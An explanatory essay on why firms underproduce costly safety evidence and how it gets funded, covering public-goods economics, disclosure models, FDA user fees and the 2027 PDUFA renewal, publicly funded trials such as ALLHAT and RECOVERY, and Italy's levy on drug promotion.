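# Who pays for costly safety evidence when the market does not reward it

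## Why firms produce too little safety evidence

Safety evidence means findings from tests, trials, audits or monitoring that show how dangerous a product is. It can come from a clinical trial that counts heart attacks among people taking a new painkiller, a crash test, a search for flaws in a company's software, or a meter on a factory chimney. For artificial intelligence, it usually comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

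The firm that makes a product is often best placed to produce safety evidence, since it has the product, the data and the engineers. Economists nonetheless expect it to produce less than everyone else would want, for two reasons. Most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for the evidence, and a bad result hurts the firm. Outside funding can solve the first problem and still leave the firm afraid of what a test might find.

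### Benefits that go to people who do not pay

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that many people can use at once and that its provider cannot easily withhold from people who don't pay. Paul Samuelson set out the theory in 1954 (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). A public good is worth making if its combined value to all its users exceeds its cost, whereas an ordinary good has to be worth more than its cost to its buyer alone. But no single user has a reason to pay anything close to that combined value, and each would rather the others paid.

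Safety evidence is a public good only some of the time, depending on who controls its publication. Once a journal publishes the results of a trial, every doctor can use them, but until then the firm can withhold them. Safety evidence therefore illustrates why the textbook chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls the standard definition of a public good "highly restrictive".

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why information in general is hard to sell. Anyone who buys a piece of information can reproduce it at little or no cost, so the seller's monopoly may not outlast the first sale. Buyers also cannot tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, especially basic research, because research is risky,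 the researcher captures only part of its value, and one finding can serve any number of users.

Arrow was writing about invention, where a patent at least gives the inventor something to sell, but someone who discovers that a solvent damages the liver has no comparable right to sell. In *Tort Law as a Public Good*, Hemel (2016) applies Arrow's reasoning to knowledge about safety precautions, and argues that people may rationally decline to invest in such knowledge before an accident and start investing afterwards, when a lawsuit offers a reward for it.

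Suppose a study of a product's risks costs $4 million, and ten parties could use the results: the maker, which could fix faults, and nine others, such as hospitals, insurers and rival makers with similar designs. Each values the results at $1 million, so the study is worth $10 million in all, or $6 million more than it costs. But the maker would spend $4 million to get $1 million in value, so it declines, as would any of the other nine. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $400,000 and come out $600,000 ahead, but any one of them would gain more by letting the others pay.

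### The incentive not to know

Now add a one-in-five chance that the study finds a serious fault, and suppose that publishing the fault would cost the maker $15 million in lost sales and legal claims. The expected loss is $3 million. The maker's expected gain or loss from going ahead then depends on who pays and on what happens to a bad result:

| Who pays the $4 million | A bad result becomes public | The maker can keep a bad result secret |
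|---|---|---|
| The maker | −$6 million | −$3 million |
| Someone else | −$2 million | +$1 million |

The maker volunteers only if someone else pays for the study and it can withhold the result. The other nine then never learn the finding they most need. Society should still want the study done and published. Much of the maker's $15 million expected loss is a transfer, since lost sales go partly to competitors and damages go to injured people. Even if all of it counts as a real cost, the study leaves a surplus of $3 million.

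A full subsidy with compulsory publication would persuade the maker to test only if the chance of a bad result were below one in fifteen. For a given loss from a bad result, free testing therefore attracts makers whose products are probably safe and deters those whose products most need testing.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2010) modelled this trade-off more fully in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, firms can pay to learn how harmful their products are. They compared a rule that requires firms to publish what they learn with one that lets firms choose. Mandatory publication gives buyers everything the firms know, but fewer firms test, because test results are worth less to a firm that can't keep quiet about bad ones. Either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which.

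Their result is milder than the invented example in one respect, which is that a test always has some value to the firms in their model, even under forced publication. Buyers already pay less for a product to allow for the average expected harm, so good news raises profits much as bad news lowers them, and a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. When demand falls in a straight line as price rises, the firm's benefit from testing is exactly half the benefit to society. Firms therefore test too little, but they would not refuse a free test. A firm would refuse one only if it had more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news, as it would with a product that buyers already presume to be safe.

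Legal liability does not necessarily discourage firms from looking for evidence of danger. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so ignorance is no protection. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a firm that can find out about a danger at a fixed cost. According to the summary in *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), strict liability gives that firm the right incentive both to learn and to take care. Under negligence rules, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. These rules work if the court considers what the firm ought to have known, but fail if it sets the standard by what the firm actually knew, presumably because the firm can then lower the standard by not looking.

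That is a real point against the simple story that liability makes firms avert their eyes. But it relies on courts that can identify the harm and on firms that pay for all of it, and there are several ways for this to break down:

- Injured people need science to show what caused their injury. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that would supply it.
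- A firm may be unable to pay for the damage it does. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, start from this case, in which limited liability shields the firm from part of the cost.
- The firm may have insurance. An untested firm can buy cover at a price that reflects the average risk, while a test would reveal whether it belongs with the dangerous firms or the safe ones. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, show that a firm may then prefer not to know even when the information is free.
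- Bad results leak. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that fear of a whistle-blower can make a seller test too little. The same seller also has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product before the public notices.

Regulators' fines can have a similar effect. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, and a regulator that can act only after launch. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves an uninvestigated product on sale, and proof of harm would only bring the firm fines. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. The firm could avoid the ban by establishing this itself, but the fines would then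 take all its profit. In both cases the firm does not investigate, even though the regulator handles each product efficiently after launch. Getting the firm to investigate at all requires giving up some of that efficiency, for instance by capping fines on very dangerous products or by letting the regulator ban mildly dangerous ones without proof.

Figueroa and colleagues find that in a winner-takes-all race, each firm investigates less than a monopolist would, although several firms together may still investigate more. They illustrate the conflict over resources with OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver it, and later disbanded the team.

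This seems to happen in practice with industrial chemicals. Lin reports in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* that people encounter hundreds of chemicals daily, most of which have had little or no toxicity testing. Lin calls manufacturers' failure to test a rational response to markets, liability rules and regulation. Wagner had called this situation the "ignorance equilibrium" in an earlier *Duke Law Journal* article.

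### The argument that good firms will disclose anyway

A well-known counterargument is that buyers are suspicious of firms that stay silent. Sanford Grossman made it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981. If five firms' products score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on safety, with 5 the safest, buyers who hear nothing assume each product scores the average, 3. The firms scoring 4 and 5 therefore have reason to publish their scores. Buyers can then work out that the silent firms average 2, so the firm scoring 3 publishes, followed by the firm scoring 2. Buyers then know that the remaining firm scores 1. Economists call this unravelling, and where it happens, no law is needed to force disclosure.

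In practice, firms often do not disclose their quality voluntarily. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the argument that they will, including that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that sellers already know their own quality fully. The assumption about sellers' knowledge is the biggest problem for safety evidence, because the question is whether the firm will find out how safe its product is.

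Polinsky and Shavell show that when some firms have never tested their products, firms with bad results can hide them because buyers cannot distinguish these firms from untested ones. An untested firm would like to prove that it has nothing to hide, but the model assumes that no private auditor can certify that a firm lacks information about its product.

Firms can hide bad test results more easily when fewer firms test, as a simple case of their equilibrium condition shows. Suppose harm is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 and half of all firms have tested. Buyers will assume a harm of about 59 when a firm says nothing, so the roughly four in ten tested firms with worse results stay silent. If nine firms in ten have tested, the assumed harm rises to about 76, and roughly the worst quarter of tested firms still stay silent. Unravelling is complete only when every firm has tested.

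Dranove and Jin describe other failures that have little to do with ignorance. Restaurants did not usually post their hygiene reports until regulation required it, because diners who never think about the reports do not penalize restaurants for withholding them. All cigarette makers, even those with less harmful cigarettes, had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm because the news would have cut demand for the whole industry. Forcing disclosure addresses cases like these, but in another of their examples it leads a drug company to run fewer studies of side effects because the company would have to publish them all.

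Governments could order firms to run safety tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should make them publish it, but they doubt whether regulators know enough to require the right tests. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier rider, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last.

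### Ways of paying, and what to ask about them

Governments and industries have tried several arrangements. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, with proceeds that the law reserves for a stated purpose. A user fee is what a firm pays the regulator that reviews its product. A mandated study is one that a regulator orders a firm to carry out and pay for. A public trial is a controlled study paid for by government or another public fund and run independently of the product's maker. A prize is a reward that the funder gives only after someone delivers a specified result or piece of work. Prizes here include bounties for reporting software flaws and extra market protection for a drug.

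Auditee-pays means that the firm being audited chooses and pays its auditor, much as companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Pooled funding puts money from several payers into one fund, so that no firm directly pays its own tester.

These labels are less informative than they seem. A levy can fund an independent institute or a committee that the industry controls, and a mandated study can be published in a journal or kept in a confidential file. Four questions help identify the important differences.

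In the invented example, any arrangement that collects $4 million from the ten parties or from taxpayers avoids the problem of non-payers.

A firm that can choose its tester can pick a lenient one, and whoever writes the test decides whether it includes the heavy cyclist.

As the table shows, a maker would accept a free study if it controlled publication, but would refuse the same study if the results had to be published. An arrangement that requires publication therefore needs a way to compel the test or to run it without the maker's consent.

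A tester's pay can depend on the result in two very different ways. It may depend on whether the research succeeds, or the tester may earn more, or win the next contract, by reporting that the product is safe. Arrow saw that paying researchers by their success would expose them to risks they could only partly insure against, which is one reason research contracts tend to pay costs plus a fixed fee. Prizes have the same drawback, but the funder pays only for finished work.

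## Drug approval: makers pay for the trials and fees pay the reviewers

A company cannot sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and approval requires evidence from clinical trials. The company pays for the trials and usually also pays user fees, which fund most of the FDA's review of the results.

### How a ban on sales produces evidence

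Congress created this ban in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people because its maker had dissolved it in a poisonous solvent. No law required the maker to test the mixture. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it if the FDA did not object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required firms to get FDA approval before selling a new drug. Firms also had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

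The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, so the FDA's review of them showed how much evidence makers had needed to sell a drug without that law. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 of these products and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

In *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007), the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg argued that the FDA causes firms to produce valuable, credible information about what drugs do. She added this role to the usual description of the FDA as a gatekeeper that protects patients and, in its critics' view, slows innovation. A regulator that controls access to the market is well placed to make firms produce such information.

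The hypothetical maker from earlier refused even a free study if the results had to be public. Under a ban, it would pay for the study itself, because it would have no sales of an untested product to protect. The study costs $4 million and has a four-in-five chance of a good result, which would open a market worth $50 million in profit, so the expected return is $40 million. The maker would also gain nothing by hiding a bad result, since the regulator would keep the product off the market either way.

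In *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents*, Thomas Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated the cost of the 138 pivotal trials behind 59 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. Pivotal trials supply the main evidence for approval. The median trial cost $19 million, but costs ranged from under $5 million, for tiny trials in rare diseases, to $347 million. Firms hope to recover this money, along with the cost of the drugs that fail, through the prices they can charge while patents keep competitors out.

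### What a firm pays the FDA, and what it gets

Taxpayers paid for the FDA to review the evidence until 1992, when reviews were taking more than two years on average. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies and hire more reviewers, in return for a promise to work to deadlines.

1. Congress authorises the fees for five years at a time and sets a revenue target, which the FDA adjusts each year. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives a base of $1.515 billion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, before inflation and other adjustments.
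2. The FDA aims to collect 20% of the target from new applications and 80% from an annual charge on drugs it has already approved. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists the current rates: $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data, half that for one that does not, and $416,857 a year for each approved product.
3. The firm pays the application fee when it applies. Small businesses pay nothing for their first application, and drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt.
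4. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it refuses, the firm gets 75% of its fee back.
5. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the clock then starts. The FDA aims to act on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, which leaves a firm waiting about twelve or eight months in all.
6. The FDA either approves the drug or sends a letter listing what is wrong with the application. The firm can fix the problems and apply again without a second fee.

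The FDA must decide by the deadline, but it can decide not to approve the drug. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 shows that it met all ten of its review targets for applications received the year before. In the first round of review it approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones.

Fees have grown from a supplement into the main source of money for the FDA's drug reviews. They covered 7% of the review programme's cost in fiscal 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. To discourage Congress from simply replacing taxpayers' money with fees, the law lets the FDA spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money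 on reviews. But that minimum is the amount it spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation, so taxpayers' contribution need never grow in real terms, however much the programme grows.

### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency and the drug industry negotiate what the fees will pay for and record the terms in a "commitment letter". Congress then passes the legislation, and according to the Congressional Research Service, it has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

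Patient and consumer groups have a much smaller part in the negotiations. The log of meetings on the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with other stakeholders. Some of the 57 covered narrow technical subjects, so the count overstates the imbalance a little. Still, FDA (2026) minutes record that the consumer groups got an overview of the proposed agreement at their sixth meeting, in April 2026, where they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. At the seventh, a half-hour video call in May, officials told them that the negotiations were over.

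The FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026 and took comments until 16 October. It must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes several changes to the fees:

- A firm would pay half the application fee if its evidence included an early-stage trial based in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027.
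- Only companies based in the United States could claim the small-business waiver.
- Base revenue would fall by about $48 million, mainly through administrative savings.

The first two have little to do with the cost of reviewing a drug. They show how easily a fee can come to serve other purposes once governments and firms bargain over it. Renewal looks likely. After November's midterm elections, an FDA official said the results would probably not affect it, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

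### Have the fees captured the regulator?

Critics said the 1992 law created a dangerous conflict of interest by making the FDA too dependent on drug companies' money (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). Researchers cannot observe the same agency with and without the fees, so they have mostly studied the deadlines that came with them.

Harvard government professor Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known test, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They gathered approval times for new active ingredients going back to 1950 and found that, after the deadlines were introduced, approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared the number of safety problems that later emerged in drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the number in drugs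 approved at other times.

The late approvals had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons that other drugs had, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The interval is wide because the study had very few withdrawals. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), Carpenter gave a lower figure for these withdrawals, saying late approvals were two to three times as likely to have one. He also said they were two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

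The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and perhaps unusual group, which weakens the comparison. But his statement also supports the first half of the finding, that decisions pile up at the deadline.

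Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with a new dataset and again found both the pile-up and more safety problems among the drugs in it. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that the data contained clear errors. Confounding is a serious worry because reviewers presumably take longest over drugs with troubling or ambiguous data, and such drugs might cause more harm later even if the reviewers had unlimited time.

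The pile-up looks real, but its effect on safety is still uncertain. The studies also concern an older timetable. In 2008 the ten months ran from the day the firm applied, but for new active ingredients they now start after the 60-day check. The proposed agreement would relieve the pressure further by letting the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

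Defenders of the fees point to the delays that came before them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a submission from a business lobby, reports an average review time of more than 29 months in 1992 and a current median approval time of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. An average and a median are not quite comparable, but that difference is much too small to explain the fall. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* cites a fall in average review times from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

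People also die when the approval of an effective drug is delayed. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval under the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Their estimate of the harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Even so, these figures make it hard to favor a return to the old waiting times.

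The defenders have shown that more reviewers, working to deadlines, decide faster. Taxpayers could have paid for the same reviewers, and an agency funded entirely by taxes would face the same rush if Congress gave it the same deadlines. So neither the delays nor the pile-up is much evidence of whether industry money biases the FDA's judgement.

The renewal cycle is better evidence of influence. At the end of fiscal 2025 the FDA held enough spare fee money to run the programme for about eleven and a half weeks. If its authority to collect fees lapsed, it would soon have to cut back a programme that uses the equivalent of more than 5,000 full-time staff. The FDA therefore needs a new agreement every five years, which gives the firms that pay a strong influence over what the fees fund. Under the original Act, fees could fund only work between a firm's application and the FDA's decision. Congress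 later allowed them to fund the search for harms after approval, but that spending is now negotiated too. In December 2025 industry negotiators made a counterproposal to the FDA's plans for post-market safety. Negotiating how fees are spent is very different from buying approvals, but it may matter more because it affects which questions the agency has the staff to ask.

### Evidence the bargain does not buy

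A maker has to show that its drug works, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Many pivotal trials compare the drug with a placebo. Once two drugs for the same condition are on sale, neither maker has to test them against each other, and each risks losing sales if it does. Public funders have paid for some of these comparisons.

Once a drug's patent has expired, any manufacturer can sell it. A firm that spent $19 million to show that the drug also treated a second disease would share the extra sales with every rival, and pharmacists would often dispense the cheapest version. The ban on untested drugs does not force firms to produce this evidence, because the drug is already on the market and doctors may prescribe it for the second disease without that evidence.

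Trials are also too small and too short to find every danger. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a one-in-four chance of including a single case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 people, and one case would hardly prove that the drug was responsible. If two million people then took the drug, about 200 would suffer liver failure. A one-year trial of any size will miss a harm that takes ten years to appear. Congress has since given the FDA power to order studies after approval, and has made separate rules for testing medicines in children.

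### Money, testers, publication and pay

Makers pay for the trials, and fees and taxes pay for the review. The maker also chooses the researchers and drafts the trial plan, much as a company hires its own auditor, but FDA staff, who do not work for the maker, then examine the results. A firm can ask the FDA to assess a trial plan in advance, and the agency aims to answer within 45 days. This gives the regulator some influence over the trial's design before the maker spends $19 million on running it.

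The maker cannot withhold the trial results from the FDA if it wants approval. The FDA posts its own written assessments of the drugs it approves, so doctors can read the reviewers' reasoning as well as the maker's account. Outside researchers who want to reanalyse the underlying data have a harder time getting it, which is why the consumer groups made their request in April.

The researchers who run a trial have reason to please the firm that may hire them again. FDA reviewers have less reason to please the applicant, because the application fee is due whatever they decide, and the FDA pools the money instead of treating it as payment for a particular review. Approval does bring in annual product charges, but one application can generate at most five, worth about $2.1 million a year, or 0.14% of the programme's base revenue. That gain is also temporary, because the FDA resets its rates every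 year to hit the revenue target, so an extra product mostly lowers the charge for the others.

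## Public drug trials and Italy's levy on drug promotion

Governments have paid for some trials that drug makers have little reason to run, including ones that compare drugs or test new uses for them. Italy funds some of these trials with a levy on what drug companies spend on promotion.

### ALLHAT: old blood pressure pills against new ones

By the early 1990s, American doctors could choose among several classes of blood pressure drug. Diuretics, which make the kidneys pass more salt and water, had been on sale since the 1950s and cost pennies a day. The newer drugs cost up to twenty times as much. Their makers had shown that the drugs lowered blood pressure, which was enough for approval, but nobody knew whether they prevented more heart attacks than diuretics did.

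The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body, set up the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT) to compare the diuretic chlorthalidone with three newer drugs, amlodipine, lisinopril and doxazosin. From 1994 its researchers recruited more than 42,000 people aged 55 or over who had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease, and randomly assigned each person to one of the four drugs. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The trial ran for eight years and cost well over $100 million.

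The institute stopped the doxazosin part in 2000, because patients taking it were developing heart failure at about twice the rate of those on the diuretic. The researchers published the results for the other 33,357 patients in December 2002:

| Within six years | Chlorthalidone (diuretic) | Amlodipine | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from coronary disease | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
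| Heart failure | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% |

So the cheapest drug prevented heart attacks as well as the others and prevented heart failure better, though somewhat more of the patients taking it developed diabetes.

No company had an obvious reason to run this trial. Chlorthalidone was a generic, so no firm stood to gain much from its success. A firm selling one of the newer drugs already had the sales, and even a tie with chlorthalidone would make its price harder to justify. Pfizer, which sold both amlodipine and doxazosin, did contribute money and pills, so companies will sometimes help pay for a comparison they expect to win. But a company in charge of the trial could have withheld the doxazosin result for longer.

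The trial changed prescribing less than its organisers had hoped. In 2003, American guidelines recommended diuretics as the first choice for most patients, and the share of treated patients taking one rose from about a third to about 40%, then levelled off. Some doctors had scientific objections. For example, about a third of the participants were Black, and lisinopril tends to lower blood pressure less in Black patients, which may explain much of its worse record on strokes. Marketing also limited the change, because sales representatives kept visiting doctors to promote the newer drugs and nobody had a commercial reason to do the same for a generic diuretic. The institute later paid for researchers to visit doctors and explain the findings. Diuretic use rose most in the places with the most visits, so a public funder that wants its evidence used may also have to pay to publicise it.

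### RECOVERY: cheap treatments for Covid-19

In March 2020 doctors were giving Covid-19 patients various existing drugs based on laboratory results and small studies. That month, researchers at the University of Oxford began the Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy (RECOVERY) with a public grant of £2.1 million. Staff at hospitals across the National Health Service (NHS) entered each patient's details on a short online form, and a computer allocated the treatment at random. The researchers tracked deaths mainly through one further form and routine health records.

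One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a steroid that had been on sale for about sixty years and cost about £5 a course. The researchers gave it to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 who received only the usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group had died, against 25.7% of the others. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%, or about one death avoided for every eight patients treated. Patients who did not need oxygen gained nothing and may have been harmed, which doctors could not have learned by giving the drug to everyone.

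The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which many hospitals were using, did not save lives. Among patients who received it, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of those who did not. This finding had no commercial value, and neither did the dexamethasone result, since any manufacturer could supply dexamethasone. The NHS adopted dexamethasone on the day of the announcement, and by March 2021 it estimated that the treatment had saved 22,000 lives in the United Kingdom and perhaps a million worldwide.

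The £2.1 million is far below the $19 million median for a pivotal drug trial, but it excludes later grants and the NHS salaries of the doctors and nurses who did much of the work. Other countries had just as many patients but ran hundreds of small trials that answered few questions.

### How the Italian levy works

ALLHAT and RECOVERY each depended on a government deciding that one question was worth the money. Italy created a standing source of funds in 2003, in the same law that established its medicines regulator, the Agenzia Italiana del Farmaco (AIFA). *Legge 326 del 2003* (Ministero della Salute, 2003) requires every drug company to declare by 30 April what it spent on promotion in the previous year, and to pay 5% of that sum, excluding staff costs. Half of the proceeds pays for drugs for patients with rare or serious diseases, including drugs not yet on the market. The other half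 pays for independent information about medicines, monitoring of side effects, training, and research, "in particular" trials that compare one drug with another.

A second law added two percentage points from 2022 and reserved them for rare diseases. According to Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 10 novembre 2021, n. 175* (2021), the extra money can pay for:

- laboratory and clinical studies
- observational studies, and registers of patients who receive a drug before it goes on sale in Italy
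- surveillance of drugs that reached the market on early evidence, without firm knowledge of their longer-term safety
- development of rare-disease drugs made from blood plasma
- tests for screening newborn babies

Suppose a company spends €10 million on promotion, including €4 million on staff. It owes 7% of the remaining €6 million, or €420,000. Of this, €120,000 goes to rare diseases, €150,000 buys drugs for patients, and €150,000 is left for research and all the other uses. Because staff spending is exempt, a company that promotes its drugs mainly through its own sales representatives pays much less than one that spends the same amount on conferences and advertising. Companies also declare their own spending. Taxpayers bear some of the cost, since the 2021 law allows for €3.29 million a year in lost revenue from the extra two percentage points, presumably because firms can deduct the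 charge from their taxable profits.

Unlike a firm that pays a user fee, a company that pays the Italian levy gets nothing in return, and its money may fund a trial of its own drug against a cheaper rival.

### Choosing the studies

AIFA chooses the topics and invites researchers to apply. Under its 2025 call, on precision medicine and antibiotic-resistant infections, applicants must belong to public or non-profit institutions. Neither the institution nor any participating clinic may hold the marketing authorisation for the drug being tested, and the lead researcher may not own its patent or have a financial interest in its maker. A company may still pay for the trial drugs. Each study can receive up to €1 million and last up to three years.

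AIFA staff first check that the proposals follow the rules. A committee then scores each one from 1 to 9 on five criteria, including originality, method and value to the health service. Proposals that score at least 25 out of 45 go onto a ranked list, which AIFA's board must approve and the agency publishes. The first eight committee members named in AIFA's *Commissione di valutazione* for the 2025 call on rare diseases all work for AIFA, so the regulator has a large say in which studies win as well as in their subject.

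AIFA also negotiates the prices that the health service pays for medicines, so it gains if a trial shows that a cheap drug is as good as an expensive one. For most purposes, this is a much better incentive than a manufacturer's, but it could lead AIFA to fund studies of cost rather than studies of rare harms that would be expensive to investigate.

### What the first calls produced

The first three calls, from 2005 to 2007, funded 151 studies for about €78 million. Rare diseases accounted for 64 of the studies but only €13.7 million of the money. Two of the 64 studies never reached the contract stage. Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016), in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, looked for publications from the remaining 62.

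By November 2015, 39 of them (63%) had published results in a peer-reviewed journal. The median time from contract to publication was 74 months, just over six years. Allowing for the shorter follow-up of later projects, Traversa and colleagues estimated a 77% chance of publication within nine years. They cite a study of 894 trials approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, of which 59% had been published in full after a median of nearly twelve years. The Italian record is respectable by that standard, though failing to publish a trial is arguably worse when the public has funded it than when a company has.

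The projects were also better designed than is usual for rare diseases. Of the 62, 39 were randomised trials, compared with about a third of the rare-disease trials in an American registry. But by the cut-off date, only 21 of these 39 had led to a publication, compared with 18 of the 23 projects without randomisation. Traversa and colleagues suggest that this is because randomised trials take longer.

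Several of the findings were plainly useful:

- In polycythaemia vera, the body makes too many red blood cells and the blood thickens. Doctors did not know how far to bring the level down. In a trial of 365 patients, those with the looser target had nearly four times the rate of major clots and cardiovascular deaths.
- People with severe haemophilia A need a clotting protein called factor VIII, which manufacturers either extract from donated plasma or make with genetically modified cells. Some patients develop antibodies that stop it working. Among 251 previously untreated patients, this happened at almost twice the rate with the genetically engineered version, which is also the more expensive one.
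- Before a stem cell transplant for acute myeloid leukaemia, doctors destroy the patient's bone marrow with drugs. One combination cut deaths from causes other than relapse within a year from 17.2% to 7.9%.

The haemophilia trial is probably the best argument for the levy. It produced safety evidence about a product already in wide use, and the makers of the engineered version had strong reasons not to look for that evidence. Italy was spending about €200 million a year on factor VIII, 80% of it on engineered products. The plasma version cost at least 30% less, so switching every patient to it would have saved around €48 million a year, more than three times what AIFA had committed to all the rare-disease studies.

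Most projects achieved less. By 2015, only 16 of the 62 projects, about a quarter, had published results that Traversa and colleagues classed as conclusive or as potential breakthroughs. They based this classification on what each study's own authors had concluded. The other 23 that had published offered promising ideas that needed further trials.

### The argument about waste

GIMBE, an Italian foundation that promotes evidence-based medicine, took a less favourable view after examining 207 projects that AIFA funded between 2005 and 2009. *La ricerca indipendente?*, a June 2016 magazine article by Tognaccini, reports its figures. On average, studies started 515 days after their grants were approved. Researchers had completed 124 studies and abandoned 44, while 36 were still running and three had never begun. Only a quarter of the projects appeared in public trial registers.

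GIMBE counted money as wasted if it had produced no results that other scientists could use. AIFA had paid €9.6 million to studies that later stopped, most often because they could not recruit enough patients, and another €4.7 million to 22 completed studies whose results were still unpublished. The total, €14.3 million, is less than a fifth of the budget for the first three calls alone.

Giuseppe Traversa, who had helped to run the programme, objected in the Italian press. In the follow-up study, he and his colleagues had also disputed the charge that stopping a study wasted public money. They argued that AIFA released funds only after checking that researchers had reached agreed milestones, and that institutions had to return any money they had not yet allocated.

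Refunds answer GIMBE only in part, because they protect the money a failed study has not spent, and GIMBE was asking what the public got for the money already spent. A trial that meets its first milestone, recruits half its patients and then stops has used a substantial sum, usually without producing an answer. But some failures are unavoidable in diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, and a funder whose trials never failed would probably be choosing questions that were too easy. GIMBE's president, Nino Cartabellotta, did not want to end the programme, and called it a virtuous model that needed better rules. AIFA has since made some changes of this sort, and from the 2012 call onwards it has held back the last instalment until the results appear in a journal.

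### Stops and restarts

AIFA dropped the rare-disease calls after 2007. In 2012 it opened its last general call before a long pause, but it did not publish the ranking until March 2016. Traversa and colleagues attribute the halt partly to scepticism about independent research, and suggest that a lack of quick results may have encouraged a short-sighted decision. The programme's median study took six years to publish, so the programme would look like a failure for most of its first decade.

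Research funds also shrank, from about €35 million in 2005 to under €10 million in 2009, on GIMBE's figures. An AIFA official told Tognaccini that research still got the same share of the levy, and that the total depended on how much companies spent on promotion. To explain the whole drop, promotional spending would have had to fall by more than 70% in four years, which seems unlikely. The first call may have had some accumulated money to spend. Still, the official had identified a weakness in the levy's design, since its income depends on companies' marketing budgets rather than on how much research the health service needs.

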